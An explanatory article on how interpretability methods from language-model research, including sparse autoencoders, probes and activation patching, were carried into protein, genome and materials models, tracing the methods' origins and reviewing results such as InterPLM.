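# How interpretability tools from AI alignment research spread into biology, chemistry and materials science, and what has come back

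## The tools and the scientific models they are applied to

Interpretability research on language models studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output, and much of it is motivated by AI safety. Since late 2024, researchers have applied its main tools to networks trained on proteins, genomes, cells, molecules and crystals. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) calls this work "nascent and growing". How much have the tools shown about those networks, or about nature? Has anything come back to change the study of language models?

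### Five kinds of scientific model

A scientific foundation model is a large neural network that researchers train on scientific data and then reuse for many tasks. Researchers have applied interpretability tools to five main kinds of these models.

- Protein language models take a protein as a string in a 20-letter alphabet, one letter per amino acid. ESM-2, the usual test case, learned by filling in blanks: training hides some of the amino acids, and the network assigns probabilities to the candidates from the letters still visible. It comes in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, and *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge* puts its training diet at roughly 65 million distinct sequences.
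- Genome models do the same kind of thing with DNA. Evo 2 takes a string of DNA letters and predicts the next one. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), its training data came to 9 trillion base pairs from all domains of life, and it can take in a million letters at once.
- Single-cell models work on measurements of how active each gene is in one cell. Such data have no natural word order, and each gene comes with a quantity attached, so, as *Transformers for single-cell RNA sequencing* explains, designers have to invent an encoding. Geneformer ranks the genes in a cell by activity, relative to how active each gene usually is, and predicts which genes belong at the hidden ranks. In the tests in *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, 15% of the genes were hidden and the network had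 20,271 to choose from. scGPT keeps the quantities, sorted into bins, and predicts the hidden values. Ranking throws away absolute amounts, a cost that *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* points out.
- Chemical language models take molecules written as SMILES, a notation that spells out atoms and bonds as a line of text. Ethanol is CCO. They learn to predict the next character or a hidden one.
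- Crystal generators are not language models at all. MatterGen, which *A generative model for inorganic materials design* introduced, is a diffusion model: it starts from noise and refines the types of atom, their coordinates and the repeating box (the lattice) that holds them, a little at a time.

ESM-2 is scored on how well it predicts hidden amino acids in a protein sequence. For each hidden position, the penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the true amino acid. The penalty is about 3.0 if the network guesses evenly among all 20 amino acids, and 0.22 if it gives the true one a probability of 0.80. The score has no term for binding sites, folds or evolution, so if the network represents any of them, it does so because they help it predict the hidden amino acids.

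### Activations, features and superposition

An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at a given layer for a given input. Most of the models above are transformers, which keep one such list for every position in the input and add to it layer by layer. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a simplified formula for one layer:

$$a_t^{\text{after}} = a_t + A_t(a_1, \dots, a_n) + M(a_t)$$

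Here $a_t$ is the list at position $t$ when it enters the layer, and $n$ is the number of positions. The attention part $A_t$, made up of several "heads", brings in information from other positions. The MLP, written $M$, is a small network that transforms what is already at position $t$.

The smallest ESM-2 has six layers, each of which represents every amino acid as a list of 320 numbers, so a protein of 300 amino acids produces six tables of 300 rows by 320 columns. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) took activations from the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2, where each row has 4,096 numbers.

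It would be convenient if each column stood for one thing. Mostly they don't: a single column tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, which has its doubters, is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Zhao's toy model shows why this can work. Let $w_i$ be the direction (of length 1) for concept $i$ and $x_i$ the strength of that concept in the input, and let the activation $h$ be the sum of all the $x_i w_i$. Measuring $h$ along the direction for concept 1 then gives

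$$w_1 \cdot h = x_1 + (w_1 \cdot w_2)\,x_2 + (w_1 \cdot w_3)\,x_3 + \dots$$

The first term, $x_1$, is the correct value, and the remaining terms are interference. For example, three concepts can share a two-dimensional space if their directions are 120 degrees apart, so that any two have an inner product of −0.5. If only concept 1 is present, at strength 1, the three measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths exactly. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of the two is measured at half its true strength. Packing concepts together this way therefore causes little interference as long as few of them occur at once. That seems likely in proteins, where most amino acids are nowhere near a zinc-binding site.

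### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a small second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, together with the inputs that switch it on, is a feature. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) sets out the basic version, with an encoder that computes feature strengths $z$ and a decoder that rebuilds the activation $x$ from them:

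$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths times a constant $\lambda$, so every active feature increases the loss.

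To see what the penalty does, suppose the activation is (3, 4), the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ is zero, and the dictionary's three directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The strengths (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both have zero reconstruction error, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for (3, 4, 0) and 0.5 for (0, 0, 5), so training moves towards the second description, which uses a single feature.

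The penalty also makes active features come out slightly too weak. Reducing the strength of that feature from 5 to 4.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but lowers the penalty by 0.005, so the total is smaller at the slightly wrong value. $\lambda$ also doesn't directly set how many features will be active, and finding a good value for it takes trial and error.

TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths for each input. In the example, if the encoder measures the activation along each direction, it gets (3, 4, 5). With $k$ = 1, TopK keeps only the 5, and the reconstruction is exact. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that TopK gave a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity than the L1 version.

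TopK gives every input the same number of features, however simple or complicated the input is. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes this as a rigid constraint. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda loosened it in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) by fixing the total number of features across a batch of inputs instead of the number for each input. Suppose a batch has two inputs, with feature strengths (5, 4, 3, 0.2) and (2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1), and $k$ = 2. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first and 2 and 0.5 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest numbers overall, 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first input gets three features and the second gets one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule after training, because otherwise a protein's features would depend on which other proteins were in the batch.

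Scientific applications use these recipes almost unchanged. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained L1 SAEs on the smallest ESM-2 model's activations for 5 million proteins, expanding the 320 numbers at each layer to 10,240 features. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applied BatchTopK to a network that builds molecules piece by piece, expanding 256 numbers to 1,024 features with $k$ = 64.

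The features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds are hypotheses about the features the network uses. Zhao notes that if two concepts always occur together in the data, no amount of training on reconstruction can reliably separate them. *Position* (2026), an audit of causal claims in interpretability papers, lists two assumptions common in SAE work: that the dictionary matches the network's own features rather than an arbitrary rotation of them, and that the features do not split into simpler ones.

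### Probes

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on activations to see whether they can predict some known property from them. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where $x$ is the activation and $p$ is the estimated probability of "yes". For Evo 2 that means 4,096 weights and one offset. The *Screening of Biosecurity Features* team trained probes of this kind on layer 26, which they chose because earlier SAE work had found features there for basic elements such as protein-coding stretches of DNA.

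Unlike an SAE, a probe needs labels, so it can only find what someone thought to look for. If it does well on examples held out from its training, the activation contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. But the network may not use that information. For example, a layer might carry the proportion of G and C letters in a stretch of DNA simply because the input contains it, without any later layer using it. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

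### Ablation and steering

Researchers test whether the network uses a component or feature by interfering with it. In ablation, they remove it, usually by setting it to zero, and measure what changes. Zero isn't neutral for most components, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to substitute the component's average over a dataset.

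*Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) used ablation on the smallest ESM-2 to study one of the simplest rules in protein biology, that proteins start with the amino acid methionine. When the first amino acid was hidden, the network nearly always predicted methionine. Zeroing the attention part of the last layer at that position broke the prediction in 91% of sequences, and zeroing one of its heads broke it in about 65%. No other head in the layer had much effect.

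An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for the one removed. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in language models that do little until another head fails. In one study, the backups compensated for about 70% of the removed head's contribution, so the ablation showed only about 30% of it.

Steering adds or strengthens a direction $d$ in the activation, $a \leftarrow a + \alpha d$, to change the output. Simon and Zou steered features that activate at every third amino acid in collagen-like proteins, where glycine repeats at that interval. They took a short sequence with one glycine and a blank three positions later, and strengthened the features only at the glycine. The predicted probability of glycine rose at the blank too. Features that detect glycine regardless of spacing had no such effect at a distance. To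 keep the SAE's reconstruction errors from affecting the result, they edited its reconstruction and then added back the part of the activation it had failed to reconstruct.

If ablating a component removes a behaviour, that suggests the network needs the component for that behaviour. Steering can show that a direction is enough to produce the behaviour, but it may change the network's activations in a way that no natural input would.

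### Activation patching

Deleting a component removes everything it carried, relevant or not. Activation patching is more selective. It copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see how much of the output that activation accounts for. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example from language models, using the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". A second prompt, "The Louvre is in", changes the landmark but keeps the language, grammar and type of question the same. Copying an activation between these two runs can therefore change the output only if the activation comes from a component that deals with the landmark.

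The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a clean input that produces the behaviour and a corrupted input that resembles it but doesn't.
2. Run the model on the clean input and save its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted input and record the output.
4. Run it on the corrupted input again, this time overwriting one chosen activation with the saved clean one.
5. Measure how far the output has moved back, then repeat for other layers and positions.

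Zhao gives the usual recovery score, with $m$ for whatever number measures the behaviour:

$$\rho = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose a protein model gives the correct amino acid at a hidden position a probability of 0.80, and changing an amino acid that is distant in the sequence but touches the hidden one in the folded protein lowers this to 0.20. Copying the clean activation at one layer and position into the corrupted run raises the probability to 0.65. The score is (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, so that activation restores 75% of the lost probability. The score is below 0 if a patch lowers the probability further, and above 1 if it raises the probability past its original value.

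*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring the difference between two logits rather than probability, such as the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Logits are the raw scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. Measuring their difference also reveals components that make the right answer less likely. Jedryszek and Crook used a measure of this type, the logit for methionine minus that of its strongest competitor.

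They also used patching to learn how the network tells the first position from all the others, comparing runs that had the blank at the start of a protein with runs that had it somewhere inside. Patching the activation of the blank itself at the last layer restored the methionine prediction completely. Patching the activations of the marker that precedes every sequence did almost nothing, even though the head they had identified collects its methionine signal from that marker.

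Heimersheim and Nanda think people underrate how much the direction of copying matters. If an output needs both component A and component B, copying a clean A into the corrupted run doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but copying a corrupted A into the clean run breaks it. If either component is enough, copying a clean A into the corrupted run restores the behaviour, but copying a corrupted A into the clean run does no harm, because B is still clean. Copying from clean to corrupted therefore tests whether an activation is sufficient, while copying from corrupted to clean tests whether it is necessary. A study that ran only one of these tests can miss part of a circuit.

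A large effect is evidence that the network uses the information on inputs like the ones tested, but it provides little evidence about other inputs. *Position* adds that patching studies tend to rely on the unstated assumption that the copied activation has not triggered a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.

### Two scores: F1 and AUROC

Once researchers have a feature or a probe, they need to measure how well it matches a known property. In protein work, that property is often an annotation, which is a label in a curated database such as Swiss-Prot that marks, for example, a binding site.

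F1 combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the feature's hits that carry the label, and recall is the share of labelled items that the feature hits:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a feature switches on at 10 amino acids, 8 of them in labelled binding sites, and the database lists 16 binding-site amino acids in all, then precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62.

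A feature's F1 score depends heavily on what counts as one item when measuring recall. Simon and Zou described a feature that activated at just two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. It had no false positives on their test proteins, but its recall counted by amino acid was 0.011, for an F1 of about 0.02. When they instead counted recall by domain, so that one correct hit anywhere in a domain was enough, the same feature scored 1.0. Counting by domain is reasonable for a feature that marks a landmark within a domain, but it is also generous. *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) reports results under two ways of counting recall for SAE features from Boltz-2, a model that predicts the structure of proteins together with the molecules bound to them. At a middle layer, 29.1% of the labelled concepts had a feature with an F1 of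 at least 0.5 when recall was counted by individual unit, and 53.2% when it was counted by whole complex.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. It doesn't require a cut-off between "on" and "off". Suppose two binding sites score 0.9 and 0.4, and two other positions score 0.6 and 0.1. The binding site scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 0.75. Chance performance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

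*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used AUROC to grade written explanations of features in language models. One model described a feature, and a second used the description to predict where the feature would activate. For the most important features of a standard sparse autoencoder on Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, the average AUROC was 0.551, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. When the two models swapped roles, the average was 0.669.

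AUROC and F1 can disagree badly when the property is rare. If 10 of 1,000 amino acids are binding sites, a probe that flags 9 of them and 99 of the other 990 has an AUROC of 0.90. Its F1 is only 0.15, because 99 of the 108 amino acids it flags are not binding sites. Most properties that biologists care about are similarly rare, so a high AUROC reported without F1 or precision may be misleading.

### From the model to nature

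All of this evidence concerns the network. As Posner and colleagues write, interpretability research is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". Even when a probe finds information in the network and patching shows that the network relies on it, that information can be wrong about the biology.

The methionine circuit shows that a well-supported circuit can still give wrong predictions. Cells start proteins with methionine but often cut it off afterwards, so many mature proteins begin with a different amino acid. Jedryszek and Crook took 500 such sequences and hid the first amino acid, and the network predicted methionine for most of them. In a mixed set of 63 sequences that included shuffled proteins and random strings of amino acids, it ranked methionine first 57 times. The circuit is real, and the ablations and patches that located it are about as strong as such evidence gets.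 But it implements a tendency to predict methionine at the first position, which gives the wrong answer for exactly the proteins where a biologist would want to know.

Accurate predictions don't show that a network has learned the underlying science either. Posner and colleagues cite work by Vafa and others, who trained networks on the orbits of planets and then probed them. The networks predicted the trajectories well, but the probing found no sign that they had learned Newton's mechanics. The researchers could check this because the physics was already known. When a protein feature matches no existing label, the evidence has to come from outside the network, through experiments or physical calculations.

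## What makes a tool "alignment-originated"

Posner and colleagues trace mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations, to work on "AI safety and alignment of large models". On this account, scientists are borrowing safety researchers' tools. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, agree that a strong safety motive distinguishes the field, but add that many of its methods for observing networks are older than the field.

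Both statements can be true, because a tool's origin can mean at least four things:

- the idea: who first worked out the method, for whatever purpose
- the form: who turned it into the version that researchers now run on large networks
- the motive: what those people wanted it for, and who paid them
- the carriers: whose code, recipes and people took it into the sciences

The answers affect how to count what each field has contributed to the other. If the idea behind sparse autoencoders came from neuroscience, for instance, then language-model researchers had used an idea from biology before contributing anything to the field.

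### Two communities, one set of methods

Much of the confusion comes from a split among the people who study language models. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how the split came about. By 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the academic field that builds and studies software for handling text, were publishing analyses of what neural networks had learned about grammar. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work at OpenAI on image networks, to distinguish the study of circuits inside a network from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to the network's answer.

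When Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, it attracted newcomers from outside NLP, many of whom feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023, these newcomers published mostly on blogs and forums. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, gave millions of dollars in grants. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recounts that many NLP researchers accused the newcomers of "rediscovering" existing methods.

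Saphra and Wiegreffe found people using "mechanistic" in four ways. Strictly, it describes research that establishes causal mechanisms inside a network. More loosely, it describes any research that looks at a network's internals. It can also mean work by people from the alignment-linked community, or simply all interpretability research. If the word means work by that community, a method becomes mechanistic when its members use it. "Alignment-originated" can likewise be stretched to cover methods that alignment researchers adopted but did not develop.

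The early NLP papers were mostly about grammar, translation and social bias, which is hard to reconcile with the description in *Unboxing the Black Box* of the two communities as united by the goal of AI safety. The history also goes back much further than either community. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the first mechanistic interpretability study was arguably the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks. In it, Rumelhart and colleagues inspected every weight in their small network to see whether it had learned the rule they expected.

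### Sparse autoencoders

The idea behind the SAE comes from research on vision. In 1996 and 1997, Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried to explain why many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at particular angles. They trained a dictionary to rebuild each small patch of a natural photograph from as few entries as possible, and the entries it learned looked like those edges.

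Their method is sparse coding, which in its usual modern form minimises essentially the same loss as an L1 SAE. Sparse coding searches for the best feature strengths afresh for each input, whereas an SAE trains an encoder to estimate them in a single step. The single step takes far less computation over millions of activations but can miss the best strengths.

NLP researchers were applying sparse dictionaries to word vectors by 2015. In 2021, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, by Yun, Chen, Olshausen and a colleague, applied one to BERT, a 12-layer language model. The team trained a single dictionary on the activations of all the layers and looked at the words that activated each entry most strongly. One entry responded to every sense of the word "left" at the input, but by layer 4 it responded mainly to the verb. A classifier that used only this entry's strength could tell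 the verb from other uses with an F1 of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. Another entry, which the team had not expected, responded to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)".

Yun and colleagues gave no safety reason for the work. They wanted to find structures that nobody had thought to probe for, and many biologists now have the same aim when they study protein models.

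Alignment researchers developed the version of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that biologists later adopted. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed superposition as the reason single neurons respond to unrelated things. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge then suggested SAEs as a remedy in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues tried them on two small language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Training an SAE took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

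They also tested the features in two ways. First, they had GPT-4 describe the features and scored each description by how well GPT-3.5 could predict the feature's activations from it. On average, SAE features scored higher than single neurons or the components found by older statistical methods, though the advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer. Second, they patched features to change which name the model would use to complete a sentence about two people in a shop. This took fewer edits than patching principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. However, the SAEs lost a good deal of information. Replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

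Cunningham and colleagues explicitly motivated their SAE work by the risk that AI systems might deceive people. They hoped it would lead to "enumerative safety", a complete list of a model's features that could be used to guarantee the model will not do anything dangerous. Their funding came partly from the Long Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, both major funders of AI safety research, and from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Anthropic published its own SAE work on a small model in 2023, and in 2024 scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models.

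Migliorini and colleagues, whose PairSAE looks for features in the structure-prediction model Boltz-2, cite both Olshausen and Field and the Anthropic papers. Most of their method comes from language-model research, including BatchTopK, a nested "Matryoshka" loss meant to keep features usable across dictionary sizes, and an extra term from OpenAI's SAE work that revives features that never activate. The team, who worked at a biotechnology company and a university, had to adapt this method because Boltz-2 keeps a separate list of numbers for every pair of positions. A protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 such lists, and an ordinary SAE would produce a separate set of features for each pair. They first compressed the pairs into a summary for each position, and then trained one set of features to reconstruct both kinds of activation.

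### Probes

Researchers usually credit linear probes to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) does so, for example. In 2016 Alain and Bengio trained simple classifiers on each layer of image networks to see how easily the classes could be told apart there. Mueller and colleagues cite two papers from 2015 that had already trained classifiers on a network's internal numbers, in this case word vectors. NLP researchers soon extended the method to translation systems and language models to find out whether the networks had learned grammar.

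NLP researchers also discovered how probes can mislead. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that in badly designed experiments, many probes seemed to extract more information from random word vectors than from trained ones. This happened because a probe can learn the task by itself if it has enough examples. Researchers later addressed this by adding control tasks and penalizing complicated probes.

Neuroscientists had the same trouble with brain recordings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

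Probes were used in biology as early as 2019, when Alexander Rives and colleagues used learned linear maps to read structural and functional properties of proteins from a transformer's activations. So probes did not originate in alignment research on any of the four counts. Alignment researchers later adapted them to their own questions, such as whether a language model internally represents a statement as true.

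### Activation patching

Activation patching descends from causal mediation analysis, a method with roots in medicine. Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Causal mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect on the disease from its effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland worked on separating such effects in 1992, as did the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who used the aspirin example, in 2001.

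Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated single neurons and attention heads as the aspirin. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Given the words "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%. They measured the bias with the ratio

$$y = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})}$$

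which is 0.14 here. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. The total effect of the change, as a proportion of the starting value, is

$$\text{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1 = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 93$$

To find the indirect effect through one neuron, they left "nurse" in the sentence but gave that neuron the activation it has when "man" replaces "nurse". If this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, say, the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.21 / 0.14 − 1 = 0.5. To find the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at the value it had with "nurse". The indirect-effect experiment is activation patching under a different name.

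The method works better on networks than on patients. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so epidemiologists have to estimate the missing outcome from other people. Vig and colleagues could run the same sentence through the same network as often as they liked. They found that a few attention heads accounted for most of the bias. Changing 4% to 8% of the heads produced the full effect of changing all of them, with the percentage depending on the size of the model and the set of sentences.

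Kulumba and colleagues credit this study with introducing activation patching, while Saphra and Wiegreffe credit it together with work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues from the same year. Mueller and colleagues describe earlier experiments, from 2017 and 2018, in which researchers switched neurons on or off, or used a probe to work out how to alter a network's activations. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, instead attributed patching to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models. He counted patching as a mechanistic method but did not count that paper as mechanistic research.

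The 2020 study was about fairness and does not seem to have been motivated by AI safety. Its acknowledgements list a Siebel Fellowship and Harvard's Mind, Brain, and Behavior Initiative. Someone who counts social bias as a safety problem could still call the study safety research, but by that standard a large part of NLP would also qualify. Alignment researchers contributed more to patching's later development, including much of the practical advice on choosing inputs, measures and the direction of copying. Nanda co-wrote two of the standard guides.

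Ablation also has an older counterpart in the lesions neuroscientists make in animal brains. Hu and colleagues describe a zebra finch brain region that seems to matter for song. Briefly silencing it disrupts the song immediately, but after a permanent lesion the bird soon recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect overstates what the region itself does. Backup heads complicate ablation in language models too, to a degree that varies by input.

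### Protein models in 2020

Jesse Vig was also first author of a second paper, *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020), which took methods that NLP researchers had used on BERT and applied them to five protein language models. The team, most of whom worked at Salesforce, wanted to expose hidden biases and spurious correlations, and to help biologists learn from the models. Alignment played no part in the work, so it doesn't fit a simple story of safety tools spreading into science.

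They concentrated on attention weights. When an attention head processes position $i$, it assigns every position $j$ a weight $\alpha_{i,j}$, and the weights sum to 1. The team kept only weights above 0.3 and asked how often these strong links joined two amino acids that touch in the folded protein. For one head, the score over all pairs in the data is

$$p = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } \alpha_{i,j} > 0.3 \text{ that are in contact}}{\text{number of pairs with } \alpha_{i,j} > 0.3}$$

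Two amino acids counted as in contact if they were at least six positions apart in the sequence but within 8 angstroms (0.8 billionths of a metre) of each other in the folded structure. Of all pairs, 1.3% met this definition, compared with 44.5% to 63.2% of the strong links in each model's best head, depending on the model. The models were trained only on sequences. A plausible explanation is that amino acids in contact constrain each other, so a head that links a hidden amino acid to its partner helps the model predict the hidden one.

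Other heads concentrated on binding sites. These made up 4.8% of positions, but in four of the five models, about half of some heads' strong links went to them. In the fifth, the highest share for any head was only 15.1%. In one model, amino acids that readily replace one another in evolution also tended to receive attention from the same heads. The correlation between the two measures was 0.73, compared with −0.02 when the attention weights were shuffled.

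The highest contact score came from a model with 480 heads, and the best of 480 will look good partly by luck. To guard against this, the team corrected its significance tests for the number of heads and compared the results with those from shuffled weights. The gap between 1.3% and 63.2% is also far too large to be luck, but it doesn't show that the model uses the head to make its predictions. Vig and colleagues called their analyses "purely associative" and cited the gender-bias study when explaining what they had not attempted. Vig had already helped introduce the causal method, but the team didn't use it in the protein study.

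They did use probes, which gave a different result for where the model represented contacts. Information about them built up gradually over many layers in the activations, but appeared mainly in the last one or two layers in the attention weights.

So by 2020, probes and attention analysis had already spread from language models to biology through academic and corporate NLP. SAEs were not yet available.

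### What biologists already had

Biologists had their own ways of examining neural networks before that. In silico mutagenesis imitates a laboratory method in which researchers mutate DNA one letter at a time and measure the effect of each change, but it replaces the measurement with a network's prediction. For a network that predicts whether a certain protein will bind to a stretch of 1,000 DNA letters, a complete map of single-letter changes takes 3,000 extra predictions, because each letter has three possible replacements. If the predicted binding drops sharply when any of eight neighbouring letters is changed but hardly moves for changes elsewhere, the network is probably relying on those eight. Researchers were making such maps for DNA networks by 2015.

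Attribution methods estimate the importance of every letter at once by working backwards through the network from its prediction. Bereska and Gavves list several that researchers use on all kinds of networks. One of them, DeepLIFT, came from a genomics group at Stanford in 2017. It compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a neutral reference input and passes the differences back to the input letters. Its developers tested it on images of handwritten digits and on simulated DNA.

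Both methods produce a score for each letter of the input. They can show that a network relies on those eight letters, but not what it computes from them. Researchers use probes, patching and SAEs to study that computation. The two groups of tools have since become harder to separate. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that mechanistic interpretability researchers have taken up gradient-based attribution again, even though Olah coined the field's name to set it apart from saliency methods.

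### Where the label fits

| Tool | Idea | Present form | Motive | Carriers into the sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Visual neuroscience | Mostly alignment researchers | Mostly AI safety | Scientists using language-model recipes |
| Probe | Machine learning and NLP, with a parallel in neuroscience | NLP researchers | Understanding what networks learn | Protein-model researchers, from 2019 |
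| Activation patching | Epidemiology and causal inference | NLP researchers, then largely alignment researchers | Fairness at first, later often AI safety | Scientists using language-model procedures |

Posner and colleagues are right to call SAEs, the first tool they mention, "alignment-originated" if they mean the present form of SAEs and the motive for developing them. The label is wrong for probes, and it describes the later refinements of patching better than the method itself.

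Scientists might have taken up SAEs without alignment research, but the evidence suggests that it influenced them. Migliorini and colleagues cite results from Cunningham's team and Anthropic as a reason to expect SAEs to work on their own model. The timing is weaker evidence. By 2021, Vig and colleagues had applied NLP methods to protein models, and Yun and colleagues had applied sparse coding to a transformer. Yet the SAE studies of protein and genome models that Migliorini and colleagues cite all date from 2024 or 2025, at least three years after Yun's paper but soon after Cunningham's. That delay could have another explanation, because ESM-2, the model that most of the protein studies examine, did not exist in 2021 either.

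## Sparse autoencoders in protein and genome models

Some biologists have run sparse autoencoders (SAEs) exactly as language-model researchers designed them, and others have redesigned them. The difference affects what can flow back. A team that uses a borrowed SAE unchanged may still produce findings or tests that interest language-model researchers, but only a team that alters the tool can return a better one. There are three degrees of uptake:

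- Copied: the encoder, decoder, loss and sparsity rule follow an existing recipe, and only the activations come from a new kind of network.
- Adapted: the SAE still rebuilds one activation at a time, but the researchers have changed its training to suit their data.
- Rebuilt: the network stores information in a form that an ordinary SAE handles badly, so the researchers have designed a new encoder or decoder.

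Most of the work on proteins and DNA falls in the first group. Protein language models represent each amino acid as a list of numbers, just as language models represent each word or word fragment, so an SAE design copied from language model research runs on them without trouble.

### InterPLM

InterPLM, by Simon and Zou, studies the smallest ESM-2 model. It copies its SAE design from earlier interpretability research and adds a way to grade the features against biological knowledge.

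Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs of 10,240 features for each of the network's six layers, varying the learning rate and L1 penalty. Each SAE trained for 500,000 steps of 2,048 activations, about a billion activations in total. The activations were shuffled, so an SAE's only information about an amino acid's neighbours was what ESM-2 had already encoded in that amino acid's activation.

To grade the features, the researchers turned Swiss-Prot annotations into yes-or-no labels for individual amino acids in 50,000 proteins and kept the 433 concepts common enough to test. They scaled each feature to a maximum activation of 1 and tried five cut-offs for counting it as "on": 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. For each pairing of a feature with a concept, they kept the cut-off with the highest F1 score, calculating precision by amino acid and recall by domain.

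For one layer, this gives 10,240 × 433 × 5, or about 22 million, F1 scores, and some will be high by chance. Simon and Zou therefore split the proteins into two halves and counted a feature only if its F1 with some concept was above 0.5 in both. They graded the neurons the same way. As a control, they also shuffled the weights of ESM-2, which destroys what it learned, and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model. The table gives the highest counts for any layer.

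| What they graded | Number per layer | Number that matched a concept | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 320 | 46 | 15 |
| SAE features | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
| SAE features, shuffled ESM-2 | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |

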